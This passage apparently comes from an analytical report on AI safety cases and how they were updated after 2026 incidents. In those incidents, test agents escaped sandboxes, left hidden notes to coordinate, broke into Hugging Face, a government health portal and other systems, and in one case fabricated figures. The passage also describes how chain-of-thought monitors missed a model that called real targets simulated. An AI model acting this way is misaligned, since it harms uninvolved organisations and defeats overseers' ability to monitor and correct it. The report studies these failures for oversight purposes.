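The incidents directly refute claims about testing rather than claims about released products, because all these agents were running without some of the safeguards that protect those products. Developers test models to obtain evidence for their safety cases, and these tests were dangerous enough to need safety cases of their own. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its containment work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

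AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A dynamic safety case is supposed to prevent the mistake of keeping an assumption after it has gone out of date. A trigger requiring AISI to review the decision before testing any more capable model would have been enough to raise the question of whether the risk was still acceptable.

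### Who noticed, and when

| Incident | Start | Who noticed | Time until noticed | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April for the earliest | Anthropic, searching old records | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, gathering records for an outside reviewer | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks |
| AISI | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring | 3 days | 7 days |
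| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security monitoring | 9 days for OpenAI | 2 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | OpenAI, searching old records | At most 54 days | At least 6 weeks |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it announced in July, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

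Some of the discoveries led to others. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. That prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. It found the January incident only while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Without the earlier announcements, Anthropic might still not know about any of the four incidents.

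Accounts differ about how OpenAI found out about the hack. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alarm went off on 19 July, that its investigators made the connection a day later, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is far better evidence than a lack of incident reports, but four known cases are a small test of how well the search works. If it detected only 80% of such incidents, it would still have a 41% chance of finding all four.

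### OpenAI's repair on 5 July

OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another on 12 May, in an internal service that stored software packages. On 26 May they reached the internet through the same service. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a later outage did not know about the notes or understand what they meant.

By 4 July the agents had used the service so heavily that it broke down. The security team blocked one known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet and set up a new message board. On 10 July they obtained working credentials for Hugging Face.

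The repair fixed one weakness but left in place the inference that agents are isolated if nobody has connected them to the internet or to one another. That inference fails if the agents share a service that has its own connection, and the rebuilt service still had one. The team that saw the messages in May had a finding that would have refuted the inference, but the finding did not reach the people deciding whether to resume testing.

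OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a substantial improvement, because an unexplained warning is now a reason to pause.

OpenAI also requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of these behaviours.

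### Anthropic's withdrawn explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they wrote in their reasoning that the systems they found were part of a simulation. Anthropic inferred that the models believed this.

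The evidence was accurate, since Mythos 5 did repeatedly write that it was in a simulation, but the inference that it believed what it wrote was weak. By September, Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with changes to what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

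Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, and says its claims about what the model believed were too strong. It also revised its July observation that its most recent model stopped attacking once it recognised that the target was real. In most of the later re-runs, that model kept attacking.

Anthropic also said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. This claim held up better. Anthropic tested it and found that one set of safeguards would have blocked all three incidents announced in July, while another, used in products such as its coding tool, would have blocked two. The claim needed to be narrowed to specify which safeguards it covered.

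Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors, which check records afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, made the same faulty inference. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, even though Anthropic no longer did so in its own analysis. The company says it is working on this. OpenAI should check its monitors for the same weakness, although some of its agents openly wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, which is easier to catch.

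AISI had less to retract, because its first account said it could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, by October, investigators had found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI had published its first account a week after the first alert, so its caution had not caused much delay.

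All three organisations mention tasks that were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the task. Some of Anthropic's models turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional target. Nobody seems to have examined the assumption that an agent will stop if it cannot finish its task, and these cases contradict it.

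Anthropic's earlier tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it added a test that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This is only limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 had also written that the real internet was simulated.

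### Which cases become public

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. It used an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking is reasonable, but if OpenAI had allowed itself a week for it, Services Australia could have started repairing the weakness three weeks earlier.

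On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six cases. In one, a model used an access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities are a sensible way to look for defeaters.

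The Medicare case was not among the six. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this was because the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense because publishing early could help attackers before the victim has repaired the weakness, but it also means that other developers learn about these cases late.

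Giving priority to new behaviour creates another gap. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A repeat counts against any claim that agents rarely behave this way, even if it teaches researchers nothing new about what agents can do. OpenAI warns that its published cases do not show how frequent misalignment is. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October the company disclosed four more cases, two of which it rated critical, months after they had happened.

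Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts in late August that list many practical changes, but neither account identifies a claim in an earlier risk report or system card that the company was withdrawing. Anthropic promised to say more in its next Risk Report. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi, said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

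That policy defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached it, and got no direct answer. An expert thought they had, on a plain reading. But the wording leaves room for dispute, and a threshold can defeat a safety claim only if people agree on when a model has crossed it.

### METR's catalogue and its dated assessment

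METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. METR found 18 cases in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably has more to do with Anthropic's willingness to publish than with its models.

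None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that erased evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. If there had been 20 such cases, each with a 5% chance of discovery, there would be a 36% chance that the catalogue included none of them. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

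Even a known incident can turn out to be much larger than it first appeared. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 700 agents had taken part, rather than one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

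METR collected the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against shutdown attempts.

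This conclusion applies to the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months. The date shows when the conclusion needs checking again. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it is released. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the model that drove it was for internal use only and an assessment tied to public releases would not have covered it.

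The report also shows that such an assessment can miss a serious incident that has already happened. An early Opus 4.6 model from Anthropic, one of the four companies, broke into outside systems in January, before the assessment window opened. Anthropic did not find out until August, so neither it nor METR could include the incident in the evidence. METR's main conclusion may well still hold, since the agent was trying to complete its exercise rather than run in secret.

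The arrangement also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its non-public information, and each could redact what it did not want published. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that a November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR has also begun checking its own tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

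### Near misses or late discoveries

On the more reassuring reading, the incidents were precursors, and people corrected the safety claims before a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured, and no patient records appear to have been accessed. Most of the agents were under test, so investigators had complete transcripts to study. OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on hold, and Anthropic paused some of its training and testing. Limited use can also reveal problems earlier. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that limited, monitored internal use of a new model had shown unwanted behaviour that its deployment evaluations had missed.

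The organisations whose systems the agents entered suffered actual intrusions, not near misses. None had agreed to take part in a test, and some learned of the intrusion weeks or months later. There had been warnings in May, when METR published its finding that agents given hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish them, and OpenAI's own staff saw agents reaching the internet. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

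The incidents were warnings about the claim that agents will not cause a catastrophe, and the organisations used them. But they were also the very harm ruled out by another claim, that agents under test will not break into other people's systems, and updating came too late for the first victims. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later agents learn to hide their tracks, the transcripts that made these corrections possible will be less useful.

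Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody had checked that this limit was in place. Anthropic now tells its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that the company had tested, so these checks have to include a serious attempt to break out.

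## What company policies and laws require after deployment

After the agent incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves what to repair and when to tell the public. In their safety policies, both companies had already promised some updating. New laws in Europe and the United States add deadlines and fines.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card accompanies a new model and mostly describes its test results. A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models as a group on a given date. A safety case also needs a standard that the evidence might fail to meet. A developer can fix an error in a system card by correcting the number, but an error in a safety case may remove the reason for letting the system run.

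Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has some of the structure of a safety case. Its chapter on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. After an incident, readers can ask which claim it undermines. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which presumably means that Anthropic has not overlooked an important route to catastrophe. Harm in an unmonitored domain could make this claim false without anyone noticing, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would test it.

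The outcome is a risk rating such as "low". Anthropic has not set a rating at which it would have to stop, and instead explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk it has found.

### What the companies promise

Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August described the models as of 15 July. If Anthropic publishes the next one six months later, the public may not learn of a change made on 16 July until mid-February 2027.

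Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis before its next regular report if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both requirements concern new models, so if an incident refutes a claim about an existing model, Anthropic can wait for the next regular report.

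Google DeepMind (2025) promises to make a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could contribute to severe harm. Staff prepare safeguards and argue that these have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the argument before general release. The company promises to keep reviewing the safeguards and the safety case afterwards, but does not say how often. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the stricter security standard in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

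OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. For a model with "Critical" capability, the same condition applies during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI says it has an ongoing commitment to reassess the safeguards.

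| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it updates | Risk Report | Safety case and safeguards | Assessment of safeguards |
| Trigger | A much more capable or riskier model | A model at a critical capability level | A model at High or Critical capability |
| Interval | 3–6 months | None given | None given |
| Reviewer | Internal staff, outsiders in some cases | Corporate governance body | Safety Advisory Group |
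| Who can restrict use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same body, before general release | Company leadership |

OpenAI's thresholds have had an effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some work on it. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed these thresholds. There were good reasons to revise the document, since much of it dated from 2023, but a company also has most to gain from loosening a limit when its models are about to reach it or have just crossed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, introduces safety cases and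 a safety review at each stage from research to public release.

Regular reporting can lead a company to correct an earlier safety verdict, as a case at Anthropic shows. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company noticed the gap only later and then retroactively downgraded the verdict in its February report. That verdict had been too favourable from the day it appeared.

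Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and it did so in this case. The policy does much less to ensure that anyone finds such departures quickly. An outside firm is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that check explicitly excludes substantive outcomes.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society) and report serious incidents. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a provider's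 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Model Report it requires is closer to a dynamic safety case than anything in the companies' own policies. Before release, the developer must explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's Gemini safety case had asked for much the same thing.

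The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risk has grown. For its most capable models, the developer must repeat the full assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees more of the argument than the public does.

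Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. If a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

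Even then, these duties would not apply to the online shop's refund agent, because customer service is not on the list. The agent's supplier could still have duties as the provider of the underlying model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

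The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped with weapons or evaded control. Smaller harms from separate incidents do not qualify, even if their total exceeds these thresholds. An intrusion that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, generally counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

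New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban, which was the bill's only limit on risk, and made the law similar to California's.

| | EU Code (general-purpose models) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California | New York |
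|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline after a death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days for a critical safety incident | 72 hours for a safety incident |
| Other deadlines | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 15 for other serious incidents | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | – |

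These periods start only when a company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so no deadline applies if a customer blames a fire on the heater.

The most visible effect of these laws so far has been new compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders have no official count of how many incidents developers have reported.

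California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published under state law, which gives the developer a reason to put ambitious promises in a separate document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would override significant parts of state law.

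### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

American medical device makers normally need a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for makers who retrain their software often. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test each one, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

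Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of eye disease in photographs. Its plan allows retraining on pictures from new cameras if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the software's detection rate is still at least 90%. A retrained version that finds 470 of 500 cases has a detection rate of 94%, and the lower end of the interval is about 92%, so the company can release it. A version that finds 47 of 50 has the same detection rate, but the lower end is about 84%, so the company has to test it on more cases before releasing it.

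This combines updating with a limit agreed beforehand. The regulator does not need to know what the next version will look like, because it has approved the test that every version must pass. The 90% figure also stays fixed, so a series of small declines cannot lower the standard. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the initial assessment covered.

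The method works because the software does one task and someone can establish the right answer for each photograph. The shop could write such a plan for payments that lets any new model take over as long as the $20,000 monthly limit stays in place and the payment system passes its tests. For heater advice, it would first have to decide how many dangerous replies are acceptable and pay a heating engineer to grade a sample of each new model's replies. A developer of a general-purpose model would need a criterion like this for every important use, including uses its customers have not thought of yet.

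A change plan also provides little information about harm that its tests do not measure. The FDA still relies on incident reports to learn about such harm, and these reports are patchy for AI.

### How much each regime demands

| Regime | Must the developer show a bound before release? | Must it look for harm outside listed categories? | What must happen when a claim fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, it states the risk and justifies it | Partly, it explains how it chose which threats to assess | A report, after which executives decide |
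| Google DeepMind | An acceptable level of risk from listed capabilities | Mostly no | Review of the case and safeguards, without a deadline |
| OpenAI | Sufficiently minimised risk from listed capabilities | Mostly no | Reassessment, after which leadership decides |
| EU Code | Yes, against risk levels the developer defines | Yes, if the harm could be large-scale | Reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it |
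| EU AI Act, high-risk | Acceptable remaining risk, with no set figure | Yes, using data from operation | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
| California and New York | No | No | A report if the incident qualifies |
| FDA change plan | Yes, test criteria for each change | Not under the plan itself | The change cannot go ahead |

None of these regimes sets a maximum probability of harm, such as the 1 in 10 million a year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Where a limit exists, the developer usually proposes it. The European rules go furthest in requiring companies to look for unlisted harms, but the Code has them look for systemic risks. A moderate harm that few people report could be too small to count as systemic, or could appear to be.

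### When developers judge their own evidence

Developers know their models best, and some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. But developers also lose money and time if they conclude that a model is too risky. The more likely they would be to give an unsafe model a favourable verdict, the less readers should trust such a verdict from them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of models are acceptable and that assessors approve 95% of those. If they also approve 10% of the unacceptable ones, an approved model has a 0.76/(0.76 + 0.02), or 97%, chance of being acceptable. If commercial pressure leads them to approve 60% of the unacceptable ones, the chance falls to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or 86%. Readers then learn little from an approval, because any model had an 80% chance of being acceptable before it was assessed. This can happen without anyone lying if assessors scrutinise unwelcome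 results more closely than welcome ones.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that decision leaves much room for judgement. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions, the company must obtain an outside review. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

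Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a defensible reason. But the change rules out one way of crossing the threshold, and Anthropic made it a week before the date that its August report covers.

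In that report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range is so wide, reasonable people can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes it very important who decides.

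In an earlier outside review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own later tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field of research. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of reports is weaker, since a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, so the review improved the argument even though the conclusion stayed the same.

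Critics' deeper objection is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises, and that a policy its owner can change at any time ultimately depends on trust. Anthropic may be right about competition, but its argument also supports having a regulator set the limit for everyone, which Anthropic says would probably be best.

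Outside reviewers can evaluate little without access from the companies they review, and those companies can limit what they publish. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November review, although METR could disclose that it had done so. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's extensive redactions to METR's study of Anthropic's pace of progress made the work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

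Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, can also demand an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observed that the trust had not demanded one for the August report. METR conducted its review under a separate arrangement.

Companies have recently offered outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, though NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between companies and evaluators as lopsided and without uniform rules. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic will give evaluators the same access as employees and let them report incidents. OpenAI agreed to do the same. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research,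 Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Such access would make it harder for a company to overlook a missing filter for 11 months or to select only favourable evidence. But the assessors see only what employees can see, and they need the company's invitation, whereas a regulator can demand access.

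## Limits set before deployment

The online shop's logs cannot show whether the refund agent's advice has caused a fire. When nobody can watch an effect, any assurance about it has to rest on something the shop can establish before it switches the agent on. Such a limit can have four kinds of basis:

| Basis | The shop's version | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails whenever it tries to complete the record-editing form | Tests reveal everything the model can do in use |
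| Access | The agent has no login for the form | The shop has found and closed every route to the records |
| Scale or reversibility | The agent's account receives $20,000 a month, and payments leave it after three days | The harm cannot outgrow what the shop has capped, and someone checks the payments during the delay |
| Formal guarantee | A mathematical proof that no sequence of requests can produce refunds above an order's price | The proof's description of the world includes every effect that matters |

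The payment account caps direct losses at $240,000 a year, even from tricks nobody has foreseen, but it does not limit the effects of what the agent tells customers. Even the shop's own losses could exceed that sum if a court awarded damages for a fire, because the shop would have to pay them from its other funds.

### Evidence that a model lacks an ability

If a model could not cause a certain harm even when it tried, with no safeguards, nobody would need to watch for that harm. Buhl and colleagues based their 2024 sketch of a safety case on this inference. In it, a hypothetical developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that the model crosses none of them. The researchers did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models.

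Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists ways in which the model could help an attacker, including at least the easiest. One is helping a technically minded person without security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. It chooses tasks that stand in for a real attack, such as exercises in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
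3. It tests the model with good prompts, tools and extra training, and shows that the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The developer then infers that a model unable to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This inference holds only if the tests bring out the model's full ability and attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists unresolved objections to a similar argument about stealth and situational awareness. A model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, and tools or memory may add abilities that the tested version lacked. A model may also use abilities no human has to get past oversight without the kind of stealth that the tests measure.

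Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which the developer tests for, and novel ones, which it monitors for after release. If a novel attack appears, the developer revises the safety case and, if necessary, takes the model offline. Even within cybersecurity, then, the template relies on updating to handle unforeseen attacks. They acknowledge that novel attacks could do harm before anyone responds, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that nobody can effectively take a published model offline.

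Inability arguments also cover only harms that require skill to cause. The refund agent is dangerous to people with faulty heaters because it knows too little about heaters, and a test for dangerous abilities would not reveal that.

### How far capability gains have weakened the argument

Developers relied largely on inability arguments in 2024, which test results partly supported. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the best models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023. By 2025 the figure was about 50%, and one model had completed a task requiring up to ten years of experience. AISI may not define an apprentice exactly as the template does, but models were clearly approaching the template's threshold.

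In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that two models had scored nearly 100% on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that the models broke into it the first time AISI used it.

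Zero Energy had no human defenders and was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, so the result does not show that these models could break into any well-defended organisation. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, but this is the right way to test an inability argument, which has to hold without them. Both models devised techniques that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called it speculative whether AI would lead to novel attacks.

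The trend is similar in biology. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet (Transformer, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*).

Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. A developer who had allowed for a year of progress at the November rate would have planned for a 2.8-fold increase in task length. At the February rate, models would have reached that level in seven months.

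Inability arguments can still support claims about weaker models, but developers of the strongest models increasingly need a different argument. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The safety of this arrangement depends on who can use which abilities.

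### Limits on access

Lee and colleagues call this a control argument. Developers who make it accept that the system is capable of serious harm, but show that its design or configuration prevents it from causing that harm. The argument assumes that the designers have found and closed every route to the harm.

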